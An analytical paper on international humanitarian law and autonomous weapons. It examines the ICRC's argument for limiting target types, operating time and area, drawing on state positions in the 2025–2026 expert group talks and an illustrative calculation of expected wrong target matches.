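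If it does count, none of the limits applies. Under the set of elements, a commander who sends one munition to search for one radar would have to consider the target type, duration and area, but a commander who approves four hundred machine-nominated targets at once would not. Nigeria listed protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the safeguards in the June text. Those safeguards concern autonomous weapons, so they too might not cover an officer approving a long list of targets. IHL would still apply in full, as France noted about systems outside the definition.

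The ICRC position paper leaves decision-support tools outside its scope. It does not call them harmless, and it also leaves out ethics and accountability, which the ICRC plainly considers important. The exclusion fits the paper's main concern, which is that users do not know what an autonomous weapon will strike. By contrast, an officer with a target list can check the evidence for any entry and remove that entry.

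There is also a practical argument for excluding the software. Limits on duration and area restrict what a weapon may do by itself after launch, but a shell fired at listed coordinates does not search for anything, so a one-hour limit on its search would be meaningless. Including the software could also bring ordinary artillery under the definition whenever a staff had used a program to sort its images. Israel and China already thought parts of paragraph 25 were too broad and would probably not have accepted a broader definition.

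The argument against the exclusion is that it depends on whether software picks the targets before launch or the munition picks them afterwards, even though both may use the same kind of target profile and make the same mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, place both on a five-level scale of human control. At the second-highest level, a program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses which to attack. One level down, a program selects the targets and a human must approve them before the attack. Weapons that select and attack targets themselves occupy the two lowest levels, depending on whether a human supervises them. The paper's default policy calls for one of the two highest levels, so approving a list that software has selected would need a specific exception.

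This scale distinguishes choosing targets from approving them, a difference that paragraph 25 leaves vague. An exclusion for decision-support tools is easier to defend when officers choose from the software's suggestions than when they only approve them. The exclusion is also less convincing for limits on the number of strikes than for limits on duration and area, because a rule could cap how many targets one approval may cover, whether a person, a program or the weapon picked them.

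States could keep decision-support tools outside the definition and still address bulk approval by stating what personnel must do to count as having determined a target. Paragraph 25(c) leaves the definition open to later changes, including adding or removing types of system.

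## The legal argument for limiting an advance approval

A commander who approves a target class is approving strikes on objects that nobody has yet seen. The ICRC argues that IHL already makes such an approval lawful only within strict limits. Its fullest statement of the argument is the position paper that the ICRC first published in October 2025 and reissued that December with an executive summary and editorial changes. In five steps, the argument is:

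1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and cannot leave that judgement to a machine.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know the target, time or place of each strike.
3. The user must therefore judge, before activating the weapon, every strike it could carry out across the whole area and the whole period of operation.
4. A person can do that only if the possible strikes are few.
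5. The law should therefore limit what the weapon may strike, for how long, over what area and on what scale.

None of these steps relies on a moral objection to machines that kill, so the argument also applies to governments that have no such objection.

### Why a person has to judge

States and armed groups can meet their duties under IHL only through people, and the wording of article 57 reflects this. The ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but it holds that a person must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's methods are good enough for a given attack.

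Not everyone reads the law this way, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) found three positions in the Geneva talks. Some states and experts think that only people can apply the rules on attacks. Others care mainly about results, and would in theory let software take over part of the task if it avoided unlawful harm. A middle group keeps the responsibility with people but allows them to rely on machines, and perhaps expects them to, where this is likely to reduce harm. Under the expert group's 2019 guiding principles, humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This does not settle the matter, because a person can be responsible for a result without having made every judgement that led to it.

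The ICRC's argument does not depend on the strictest of these positions. According to SIPRI, those who would automate legal judgements and those who would not both expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects. That is enough for the later steps, because foreseeing a weapon's effects requires thinking through what it might strike. To reject this step, a state would have to claim that a commander may activate a weapon without forming any view of the consequences, which would be hard to reconcile with article 57.

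### What the user does not know

Hardly anyone disputes that the user does not know the particular target. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists three uses of autonomy, including selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon.

An officer who approves the use of an autonomous weapon has to judge much more in advance than one who sends out a patrol. A critic could reply that commanders often don't know whom their soldiers will shoot at, or where, but soldiers can look at what is in front of them and decide whether it is a lawful target. When an autonomous weapon finds something that matches its target profile, nobody makes that decision unless a supervisor has time to step in.

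How much the user knows in advance about what will be hit depends on the weapon. The crew of a close-in gun knows that whatever the gun hits will be near the ship and moving towards it at high speed, but the user of a munition that searches a city for military trucks doesn't know which street it will strike or who will be there.

### One activation, many attacks

Whether the user must judge each strike separately depends on what counts as an attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, offensive or defensive, but does not specify when an attack begins or ends.

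The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and strikes a specific person or object as a separate attack, and says all these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon. A commander who activates forty munitions may therefore start forty attacks at once, and must judge the legality of them all at that moment. Part of the ICRC's reasoning is circular, because it places the start at activation on the grounds that people must make the legal judgement and have no later chance to do so, which assumes the first step of the argument.

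The law on mines offers more independent support. The amended mines protocol of 1996 prohibits the indiscriminate "use" of mines and counts placing a mine as use, so the rule applies before anyone comes near the mine. In SIPRI's view, activating an autonomous weapon is probably the nearest equivalent to placing a mine. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, also treats activation as the starting point, because an active weapon directly endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even if the sensor has not yet detected it.

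On a rival view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, so the rules on attacks would start to apply when no person is involved. This makes less practical difference than it seems to, because article 57 also binds people who are still planning an attack. SIPRI suggests that its own comparison with mines may not apply to a weapon that people activate far away and that starts searching only when it reaches its area. If the crew can still contact the weapon when it arrives, a later starting point would have the advantage of requiring a judgement based on more recent information.

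A more serious challenge concerns the number of attacks. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the expert group, the US delegation pointed out that the rules address attacks, not the firing of weapons as such. It wrote that one firing might be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not alone be an attack.

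The scope of an "attack" matters most for proportionality. Suppose a commander launches ten munitions at ten radars, nine of them in open country and one beside an apartment block. If the whole operation is a single attack, the commander may weigh the expected deaths in the block against the advantage of destroying all ten radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh those deaths against the advantage of destroying that one radar, which may be too small to justify them.

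The ICRC accepts part of this challenge. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and six other states hold that military advantage means the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that when munitions hunt radars as part of a concerted attack on an air-defence system, the user may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the larger attack. It adds that the larger attack must be a finite event, and that the advantage of unconnected strikes must be assessed separately. A commander could therefore count what the tenth radar contributes to the enemy's network, but could not add together the advantage of destroying unrelated tanks that a weapon finds in different valleys.

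Article 51 also supports limiting an advance approval, because it forbids attackers to bombard clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. According to SIPRI, it is unsettled how far this restricts the programming of an autonomous weapon. The rule might prevent a user from sending a weapon against several distinct targets without further guidance, or it might allow this as long as the targets belong to one coherent objective.

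SIPRI also considers when an attack ends. If an attack lasts as long as it directly endangers someone, it could end when the weapon is switched off or destroyed, runs out of munitions, or stops searching. A user who changes the target profile partway through may be starting a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal judgement. Resuming a suspended attack may not count as starting a new one. A cut-off time is useful legally as well as practically, because it fixes the end of the period the user has to judge.

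### Foresight without perfect prediction

A duty to judge every possible strike could be read as a duty to predict the future, and Singapore objected to any such standard in the expert group on 1 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", and asked the chair to keep the word "anticipated" in the passage on a weapon's effects. The United Kingdom noted that article 57 also refers to expected effects and anticipated military advantage. Canada was open to adding "reasonably".

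Singapore is right about the standard, and the ICRC's paper largely takes the same view. The paper describes proportionality as a forward-looking assessment and says users should account for reasonably foreseeable changes. But it also says that users must "ensure" that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL. Nobody can ensure that in a war, so the duty is more plausible if it covers only the strikes that a reasonable commander would foresee.

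The argument still supports limits after that correction, because more becomes foreseeable as the area and duration grow. A commander who activates a weapon for half an hour over an empty valley may have no reason to expect a civilian truck. The same commander has to expect trucks if the weapon is active for six hours over a farming district, even without knowing which ones will come or on which roads. If the weapon hit one, it would be a weak defence to say that nobody could have predicted that particular truck.

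States have not said in detail how long a judgement made in advance remains valid. SIPRI found a dominant view that the judgement must be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are changeable or civilians are likely to be present. Some states and experts also argue that the duty of "constant care" for civilians requires supervision for as long as the weapon operates, with the ability to cancel the attack. Others respond that the law requires only feasible precautions. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human could hardly intervene meaningfully.

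The ICRC told the same meeting that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Air defence fits this argument fairly well, because the crew of a warship's close-in gun can make most of the judgements beforehand.

### The 2020 study and its three kinds of control

The same example shows that the fourth step, on the number of possible strikes, needs rewording. A missile may approach the ship from countless directions at any moment, yet the crew can judge these cases together because the same legal answer fits nearly all of them. But five trucks may be too many to judge in advance if any of them could be carrying either soldiers or refugees. The possible strikes need to be similar enough for the user to cover them with one judgement. The ICRC comes close to this requirement in its paper when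 it asks for targets whose legal classification will probably remain stable between activation and strike.

If similarity is what matters, there is more than one way to achieve it. Boulanin and colleagues worked this out in the 2020 study, which grew out of a two-day workshop of experts in Stockholm in June 2019. They started from three difficulties. IHL calls for value judgements that sensor readings cannot supply, the facts behind a judgement may change after activation, and users cannot fully predict what the weapon will do. In response, Boulanin and colleagues sorted the available measures into three groups:

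- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets and tasks, the time and area in which it operates, and its effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, such as self-destruction outside a set area.
- Controls on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon, for example with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human supervision let people watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

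The ICRC cited the study repeatedly in its 2021 position, whose recommended limits and conditions cover all three groups. The groups overlap because a shorter operation in a smaller area restricts the weapon, but also makes it easier to keep civilians out and leaves less time for the surroundings to change. The study has no separate limit on the number of strikes. The closest it comes is expecting users to know the type and number of munitions a weapon can deliver in an attack.

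Workshop participants tested the measures in realistic fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They found that probably no single combination suits every situation, although most situations call for measures from all three groups. When one kind of control is weak, the others have to make up for it. For example, if the enemy can jam the radio link, the crew may lose the ability to supervise the weapon, so the restrictions the crew set before launch become more important.

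This flexibility makes the scheme realistic but hard to enforce. The study's overall test is whether the user has "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where it will operate. The study offers no measure of how much smaller an area must be to compensate for a lost radio link, so two officers could apply the test in good faith and choose very different limits.

### An illustration with numbers

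A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why area and time affect that certainty so strongly, though IHL contains no such formula. Suppose a munition is searching for missile launchers in a district where civilian lorries of a similar shape ("lookalikes") also drive. The error rate is the share of lookalikes that the weapon wrongly matches to its target profile.

Expected wrong matches = civilian lookalikes per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate

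| | Small operation | Large operation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes per km² per hour | 2 | 2 |
| Area | 10 km² | 100 km² |
| Time | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Lookalikes that the weapon examines | 10 | 1,200 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected wrong matches | 0.1 | 12 |

The weapon and the traffic are the same in both columns. The large operation covers ten times the area and lasts twelve times as long, so the expected number of wrong matches rises 120-fold. The chance of at least one wrong match is just under one in ten in the small operation, but in the large one it is nearly certain. The commander of the large operation can therefore foresee harm to civilians, but not which lorry the weapon will hit. A munition with a single warhead can act on only one match, so twelve wrong matches would lead to twelve wrong strikes only if enough munitions were in the air.

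The formula assumes that traffic is steady and that the weapon examines every lookalike once. Real traffic comes in bursts. If an evacuation raised the number of lookalikes from 2 to 50 per km² per hour, the expected number of wrong matches would be 2.5 even in the small operation. A longer operation over a wider area is also more likely to coincide with such a surge.

The one-in-ten chance also assumes that errors are independent, so that misreading one lorry does not change the chance of misreading the next. In war, errors often share a cause. The ICRC lists the weather, the time of day, hacking, and enemy jamming or deception among the things that can affect an autonomous weapon's performance. A seeker might make no mistakes on ninety-nine days out of a hundred but misread every lookalike on the hundredth because of fog. Its average error rate would still be 1%, and the formula would still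 give twelve wrong matches for the large operation, but ninety-nine days would have none and the foggy day would have 1,200. If all the tests took place in clear weather, the measured error rate would be zero and the formula would predict no wrong matches. Sending more munitions with the same seeker would not help, since the fog would cause them all to make the same mistake.

Shared errors make the formula less reliable and strengthen the case for limits. In the small operation, the weapon encounters only ten lookalikes, so it can make at most ten wrong matches even if the seeker fails completely. This maximum depends on the traffic estimate but not on the error rate, which is harder to know in wartime.

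A commander cannot determine from the result whether an operation is lawful. No rule of IHL sets an acceptable number of expected wrong matches, and proportionality also depends on who is in the lorries and what the attack would achieve. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms, because their performance could be known only as a probability distribution. Applied to all weapons, this objection would also count against artillery, since a shell has only a probability of landing where the gunner aims. The objection is more convincing when nobody has been able to measure the probabilities under realistic conditions.

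### Whether a more reliable weapon could have looser limits

Under the formula, better technology can offset a larger area or a longer time. If engineers cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the weapon could search 100 km² for half an hour and the expected number of wrong matches would still be 0.1. The six-hour operation would need an error rate of about one in 12,000 to carry the same risk.

Some experts at the Stockholm workshop concluded that technology is the only limit on autonomy, so a more sophisticated weapon needs less user control during an attack. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) likewise treats weapons that do what commanders intend as helping compliance with the law. Others at the workshop replied that IHL requires humans to judge the context however good the weapon is. Boulanin and colleagues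 observe that both camps nevertheless accept the three kinds of control as a minimum. The camps disagree on whether the need for these controls will shrink as weapons improve.

A lower error rate justifies a wider area or a longer search if the main danger is that the weapon mistakes one kind of object for another, as may be the case for a munition that hunts warships on a sea where merchant ships also sail. But the error rate counts only wrong matches. A seeker that recognizes every radar will also recognize one beside an apartment block, and striking it may be unlawful even though the weapon identified it correctly. The same applies to a requisitioned bus after the soldiers have got off. Removing these dangers would require a weapon that can assess its surroundings and weigh civilian lives against military advantage, a judgement that the ICRC reserves for people.

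The duty to take precautions can count for or against using an autonomous weapon. The ICRC says that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy that duty. A commander may have to choose another weapon if it is feasible to use and would minimize civilian harm by letting a person intervene. By the same reasoning, the duty favours an accurate autonomous weapon that would foreseeably harm fewer civilians than the available artillery. Reliability can therefore be a legal reason to use an autonomous weapon, though it does not determine how long or how widely the weapon may search.

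### From a commander's duty to a new rule

The argument's last step, from what commanders must do to what the law should say, is the most open to challenge. If IHL already obliges commanders to keep an operation small enough to judge, a new rule may seem unnecessary. The United States took this position in a submission to the United Nations, saying that IHL "already provides the applicable framework" and that states should spell out how its rules apply to these weapons. Canada told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that it did not regard the measures in the chair's text as existing or cumulative obligations.

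The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead a state to impose many of the limits the ICRC proposes. But states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and the ICRC thinks a treaty would give them a common answer. A common rule would also help an officer who is under pressure to approve an operation and may overestimate how much anyone can foresee. Other people can check a cut-off time or a boundary more easily than they can check the officer's foresight.

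This argument is a good reason to require some limits in every operation, but a weaker reason to make every kind of limit compulsory, because the 2020 study shows that a tighter limit of one kind can partly make up for a looser limit of another. The ICRC wants all the measures to apply to every autonomous weapon, but accepts that their details will vary from case to case. It told the expert group that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so the commander would have to choose the figures under its approach too.

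## Limits on the types of target

Three proposals for limiting target types differ greatly in strength. The weakest is a general duty to limit the types of target, which leaves the choice of types to the state or the commander. States have accepted wording of this kind since 2023. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots (2026) both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

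The table shows what each rule would allow if it stood alone. IHL would still apply to every strike.

| Rule | Military radar | Bus carrying soldiers | Soldiers on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to limit target types | Allowed | Allowed if the user chooses that type | Allowed if the user chooses that type |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | Allowed | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
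| Ban on targeting people | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

The general duty to limit target types may require very little. An autonomous weapon cannot work without a target profile, so anyone who programs one has already limited its targets in some sense, even if the profile covers any motor vehicle. In the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, the duty requires more because the limit must help people anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A commander could hardly claim to anticipate the effects of a weapon that attacks any motor vehicle near a town, but could still choose buses as a target type if confident enough of anticipating and controlling the effects.

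The restriction to military objectives by nature would probably, but not certainly, protect soldiers on foot. Article 36 (2025) read an earlier version of the restriction as a response to the problems that anti-personnel systems pose for the rule of distinction. However, article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines only which objects are military objectives, so a state could argue that enemy soldiers are military objectives too, and that they are military by nature. An explicit ban on targeting people would settle the question.

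### Why a sensor can recognize a tank but not a troop bus

A tank's gun, turret, tracks and hot engine make it both useful in battle and recognizable. A sensor can therefore measure much the same features that make the tank a military objective, and those features rarely change between activation and strike. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, which depend on facts outside the object. Use depends on who is using the object and what for, and purpose depends on what the enemy intends. The ICRC considers the signs of such intentions too varied and too dependent on context for a generalized target profile. A munition can compare its position with a map, but the map does not show whether a location, such as a hill, still matters to the enemy.

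The civilian bus in the ICRC working paper of August 2026 illustrates the problem. Suppose an army takes over a city bus to carry forty soldiers to the front, which makes the bus a military objective. At six o'clock an enemy commander, who has watched the soldiers board on drone video, launches a munition with a target profile for that model of bus and a search area along the road. At seven the soldiers get off, and the driver picks up families leaving the front-line villages. When the munition finds the bus at half past seven, on its way back to the city, the bus is a civilian object again, but it still matches the target profile because its shape and engine heat are the same as before.

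The commander could add a further condition to the profile, such as the direction of travel, but a bus heading for the front may be going to collect civilians, and one heading away may be carrying wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects. A camera might identify soldiers by their helmets, but only if they wore them and the windows were clean. An empty bus is even harder to classify. It may be a military objective by purpose if it is on its way to fetch more troops, but it is civilian if it is returning to its depot for good, and the difference may depend on an order the driver received by telephone. The law presumes that a bus is civilian in case of doubt, so a munition that cannot determine whether a bus is civilian should not strike it.

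A person watching live video could also be mistaken about the bus, but would have had a chance to see the soldiers get off. If autonomous weapons were restricted to military objectives by nature, a commander could still aim a missile at that particular bus while it carried troops, but could not send out an autonomous weapon to look for buses.

The restriction would hamper military operations, and would affect some forces more than others. Many armed groups, and some armies, move their fighters in pickup trucks. The restriction would allow autonomous weapons to target a well-equipped army's tanks but not its opponent's trucks, and if the opponent jammed the radio link, the army might be unable to approve strikes on those trucks one by one. The ICRC uses nearly the same case to argue for the restriction. It says that a weapon that targets utility trucks repurposed by soldiers is likely to strike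 similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians, whereas one that recognizes an enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel is less likely to strike a merchant ship. Civilians are in most danger from these weapons where fighters use civilian vehicles, so any exception for such vehicles would remove much of the protection.

### Hard cases for military objectives by nature

The ICRC claims only that limiting targets to objects that are military by nature lowers the risk of an unlawful strike. Destroying such an object must still offer a definite military advantage at the time, and a target profile cannot establish that it does.

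If the enemy could tow an abandoned tank away and repair it, destroying it offers an advantage. If fire has gutted the tank, a strike achieves nothing and could kill people who are stripping it for scrap. Many towns display an old tank as a war memorial, which has the shape of a tank but no military function. A munition that required engine heat as well as shape would ignore the memorial and most wrecks, but it would also miss a working tank waiting in ambush with its engine off.

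Captured tanks cause a different problem. If the attacker's own troops are driving a captured enemy tank, a munition that is set to attack that model may kill them. If the enemy has captured one of the attacker's tanks, a target profile of enemy models will not include it, and adding it would endanger every friendly tank of that model. Neither mistake breaks the rule of distinction between civilians and combatants, but both can happen because a tank's shape does not indicate which side is using it.

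A military ambulance is a more serious case because the Geneva Conventions protect it unless someone uses it to harm the enemy. Armies often build ambulances on the same chassis as their cargo trucks, so a radar or infrared seeker may be unable to tell them apart. A camera can detect the red cross only if it is clean, lit and facing the right way. A commander could avoid some of these errors by attacking only armoured vehicles. But several armies have ambulances built on the hulls of armoured personnel carriers, and the ICRC lists those carriers among typical military objectives by nature. A weapon limited to the types on the ICRC's list could therefore still hit a protected vehicle.

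People may disagree about whether a dual-use radar is civilian or military by nature. An airport radar that also passes data to an air-defence network is a civilian object that may become a military objective by use, so the restriction would exclude it. But if a manufacturer sells the same model to airports and air forces, a seeker that compares emissions cannot distinguish an airport's radar from an air force's. A radar built for the air force remains military by nature even if it also guides airliners, but an attacker would have to include the foreseeable danger to those airliners in the proportionality assessment.

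Small drones complicate the restriction for defenders. Soldiers in current wars fit grenades to commercial quadcopters, which are not military by nature when sold. An automatic gun that protects a base against them may need to fire within seconds. Arguably, a quadcopter with a grenade attached has become a weapon, and the ICRC counts enemy weapons as military objectives by nature. But the gun's radar may not distinguish it from a quadcopter carrying a journalist's camera. States that adopted the restriction in a treaty would need to specify whether such modified civilian objects count as military by nature.

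### People inside or beside a lawful target

A tank is still a military objective when its crew is surrendering, but the attacker must not attack the crew. An attacker may destroy the empty tank once the crew has climbed out and moved away, but a strike while they are still inside would kill people who have given up. A seeker that recognizes tanks may not detect an open hatch or a white cloth. Even if it does, the meaning of these signs is uncertain. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate.

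The contrast between targeting objects and targeting people is weaker for tanks, because most tanks have people in them. It still matters to some extent, because a crew that wants to stop fighting can leave the tank, and a munition designed to target tanks should not follow them. A soldier on foot has no similar way to escape a weapon designed to target soldiers.

Neither of the ICRC's proposals would protect soldiers inside a lawful target. The proposed ban on targeting people depends on what the weapon is designed to detect, so a munition that detects a tank and kills four crew members would comply. The law on mines distinguishes between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines in the same way.

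The law treats civilians differently from soldiers. If a civilian mechanic is repairing the tank or a family is sheltering beside it, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage. The ICRC says this covers everyone who may be expected "in or near a target" during a strike. The user of an autonomous weapon must estimate this harm without knowing which tank the weapon will find, so limiting target types helps little with the estimate.

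### The dispute over targeting people

The main legal argument for the ban is that a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Their movements may look similar to a sensor, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical care. The law protects them all once they are defenceless, and no target profile is likely to cover all the ways they may behave.

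Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motive. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses protection, at least during the theft. A camera could record the whole theft without showing the motive.

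The number of weapons matters as well. IHL prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that swarms of weapons unable to recognize surrender or injury could have this result, because they might keep striking soldiers already out of the fight.

Another concern is that police forces might adopt the weapons. Human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that reacts to a person's presence checks neither condition. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse the weapons, including for terrorism. Article 36 adds that harmful bias is mainly a problem in systems that target people. For example, a profile of a "fighter" might rely on age, sex or clothing and so endanger every young man in a district.

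The arguments about policing and armed groups would still apply if the weapons became very accurate. But criminals and police forces also acquire rifles, so these arguments justify a special ban only if autonomy adds a new danger. It plausibly does, since one person could release hundreds of autonomous weapons against a crowd without needing hundreds of people willing to shoot.

#### Replies to the case for a ban

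Opponents can reply that existing law already covers these cases. Israel told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that current IHL "is sufficient for regulating the use of any weapon system" with autonomous capabilities, according to a United Nations transcript. IHL already prohibits attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, and the December 2025 draft separately prohibited making civilians the object of an attack by an autonomous weapon. On this view, using a weapon that cannot recognize surrender is already unlawful wherever surrender is likely, so a ban would newly prohibit only lawful uses.

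That is a good objection to a claim that the law has a gap, but a less convincing one to the claim that states should not judge for themselves, case by case, whether surrender is likely. The ICRC points to anti-personnel mines, for which most states found restrictions insufficient. The comparison is imperfect because mines can kill people for decades after a war, unlike a munition that shuts down after an hour. The ICRC also acknowledges that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. It therefore wants a ban before armies have the new weapons, as happened with blinding lasers.

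A second reply is that better sensors may solve the problem. On 1 September, Finland argued against requiring human intervention throughout an operation, saying that a system's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point of the authorized operation. The same ability might let a weapon hold fire when it detects raised hands. Sri Lanka told the same meeting that identifying surrender takes reasoning "that machines simply cannot perform". Neither delegation offered test results, and a fair test would also have to measure how often frightened soldiers shoot people who are trying to surrender.

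The disagreement is partly about whether recognizing surrender means perceiving a gesture or judging an intention. Better sensors can help a weapon perceive gestures. People also find intentions hard to judge, but a soldier can shout an order, wait, or see where the thief takes the weapons. Designers could instead make a weapon hold fire in every doubtful case and attack only people who were, for example, visibly firing at its own side. Such a weapon would avoid many of the errors the ICRC describes, although it could still strike someone who had just stopped firing. The ICRC's argument about denial of quarter concerns weapons that cannot recognize clear signs of surrender or injury, so it would not by itself justify banning weapons that can, which the proposed ban would also cover.

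The need to protect defended positions is a further argument against a total ban. A small garrison in a fenced area where no civilians live might face a night assault by more soldiers than its sentries could track. An automatic gun could save the garrison, and an enemy who jammed communications could prevent a distant operator from approving each shot. Singapore's air-defence example from the same debate does not directly support this argument, because incoming missiles are military objectives by nature and neither of the ICRC's proposals would stop a weapon from shooting them down. Attackers on foot also move much more slowly than missiles, so a person will more often have time to decide whether to fire. The fence may keep civilians out, but an attacker could still be wounded or surrender in front of it.

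### What armed forces do now

The ICRC bases both of its proposals on current practice, in which autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships rather than people. Anti-personnel mines, which remain in use, are an exception. The ICRC's description suggests that armed forces would currently give up little if the newer systems were restricted to military objectives by nature.

The fact that armies stay within these limits does not show that they feel legally obliged to. They may be targeting radars because radio signals make radars easy to detect, and missiles because no human can react quickly enough. If cheaper cameras and better software make other targets practical, armies may stop observing the limits.

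The evidence that this is already happening is suggestive but thin. The loosening that the ICRC described in December 2025 is a trend in military interest and investment, which indicates what armies may do next but doesn't measure how often they have already struck new types of target. The ICRC cites two 2025 publications, one from the European Parliament's research service and one from a Canadian think tank, along with older material such as a 2021 United Nations report on Libya. A loitering munition that targets radars may be offensive and still attack only military objectives by nature, so the spread of such munitions is clearer evidence of looser practice on where armies use autonomous weapons than on what they strike.

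News from 2026 reveals more about intentions than about what autonomous weapons have struck. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) describes a dispute between the US government and the company Anthropic, which did not allow the use of its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The paper also reports that the US military used Claude in its war on Iran. But software that helps staff choose targets is not an autonomous weapon, so this use does not show that such weapons now strike a wider range of objects. Panama told the expert group on 1 September that autonomous weapons were already in use, but did not say what they were used against.

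### The ICRC's proposals of August 2026 and the response

The ICRC working paper proposed two additions to the expert group's draft report so that the text would do more than restate IHL. The first, paragraph 35 bis, would have banned the development and use of autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and of any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The wording on presence and contact closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines, while the wording on target profiles extends it to weapons that search for people from a distance.

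The wording leaves some borderline cases. A munition might home in on the sound or flash of a machine gun. The gun is a military objective by nature, but either one also shows that a person is firing it, and a state could argue either way about whether the target profile represents that person. A profile for motorcycles raises a similar question, since a moving motorcycle nearly always has a visible rider.

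The other addition, paragraph 36(b) bis, would have restricted the use of these weapons to military objectives by nature. It was weaker than 35 bis in two respects. It would have been part of a list of measures for exercising human judgement and control, so its force would have depended on the list's opening sentence, whereas 35 bis was to apply "in all circumstances". It also covered only use, although the ICRC position paper recommends restricting design as well.

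On the afternoon of 1 September, the ICRC asked the expert group to restore the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. According to the United Nations transcript, none of the delegations that spoke after it that afternoon took up the request. Belgium supported the ICRC's broader aim, saying that the group should avoid merely restating IHL. Switzerland said that the practical measures had already shrunk, "perhaps already too much", but thought it too late to do more than keep what remained. None of those later speakers discussed a ban on targeting people either, although Stop Killer Robots had complained in August that states "have not addressed" anti-personnel weapons.

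Delegations did discuss the general duty. The United States proposed measures to direct a weapon's effects against military objectives, "such as adjusting the types of targets" it can engage. Choosing target types would then have been a way to comply with the existing rule. The proposal would not have excluded objects that qualify as military objectives by use, purpose or location, so the permitted types could still have included a bus carrying troops. The United Arab Emirates supported restricting target types but did not want a fixed set of criteria. Israel wanted target types mentioned only as an example of a practical tool, or else wanted the listed items deleted or heavily qualified. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances.

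China was more willing to accept limits on target types than on the scale, duration and geographical scope of an operation. It found the references to those three "quite limiting" and asked the group to keep only the reference to types of targets. In its view, different battlefields call for different ways of meeting the principle of distinction.

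## Limits on operating time and area

China wanted to delete the limits on duration and geographical scope. Judging that objection requires knowing what the two terms cover, but the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS defines neither, and each can mean three different things.

### Three ways to measure time

Suppose a drone photographs a valley at two in the afternoon. At five, a crew relies on the photographs to activate a munition, which takes half an hour to reach the valley and may strike there until half past six. A time limit could apply to any of three periods:

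- The activation period is the time for which the weapon is switched on, here an hour and a half.
- The strike window is the part of that period in which the weapon may attack, here an hour.
- The age of the information is the time since someone last checked the facts behind the approval. It is three and a half hours when the strike window opens and four and a half when it closes.

If the crew halved the strike window, the photographs could still be four hours old at the last strike. Sending the drone back over the valley at five instead would provide new photographs that were at most an hour and a half old, with no change to the munition's settings. The ICRC reads the duty to take precautions as requiring such checks, with attackers collecting and analysing up-to-date information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

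"Duration" in the drafts most naturally means the activation period or the strike window, so a state could set a short duration and still act on day-old photographs. Commanders could avoid this by counting the cut-off time from the last check rather than from launch.

### Where a weapon may fly, search and cause damage

An area limit can apply to three areas. The flight area is where the weapon may travel, including its route to the target. The search area is where it may select targets. The effects area is where blast, fragments or debris may reach.

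A weapon that stays inside its flight area can still attack a target outside it. The radar-hunting munition might stay within its 20-by-20-kilometre square and pick up a radar beyond it, because a receiver measures a signal's direction more easily than its distance. The software therefore has to check the target's position as well as the munition's.

The effects area extends beyond the search area. If fragments can fly 200 metres and the munition's estimate of a position may be off by 50, a crew that wants to protect a village has to end the search area at least 250 metres from the nearest house. Indirect harm can reach much further. A strike on a radar might also cut the power to a water pump in the next town, and the ICRC sets no geographic limit on the foreseeable harm that attackers must consider.

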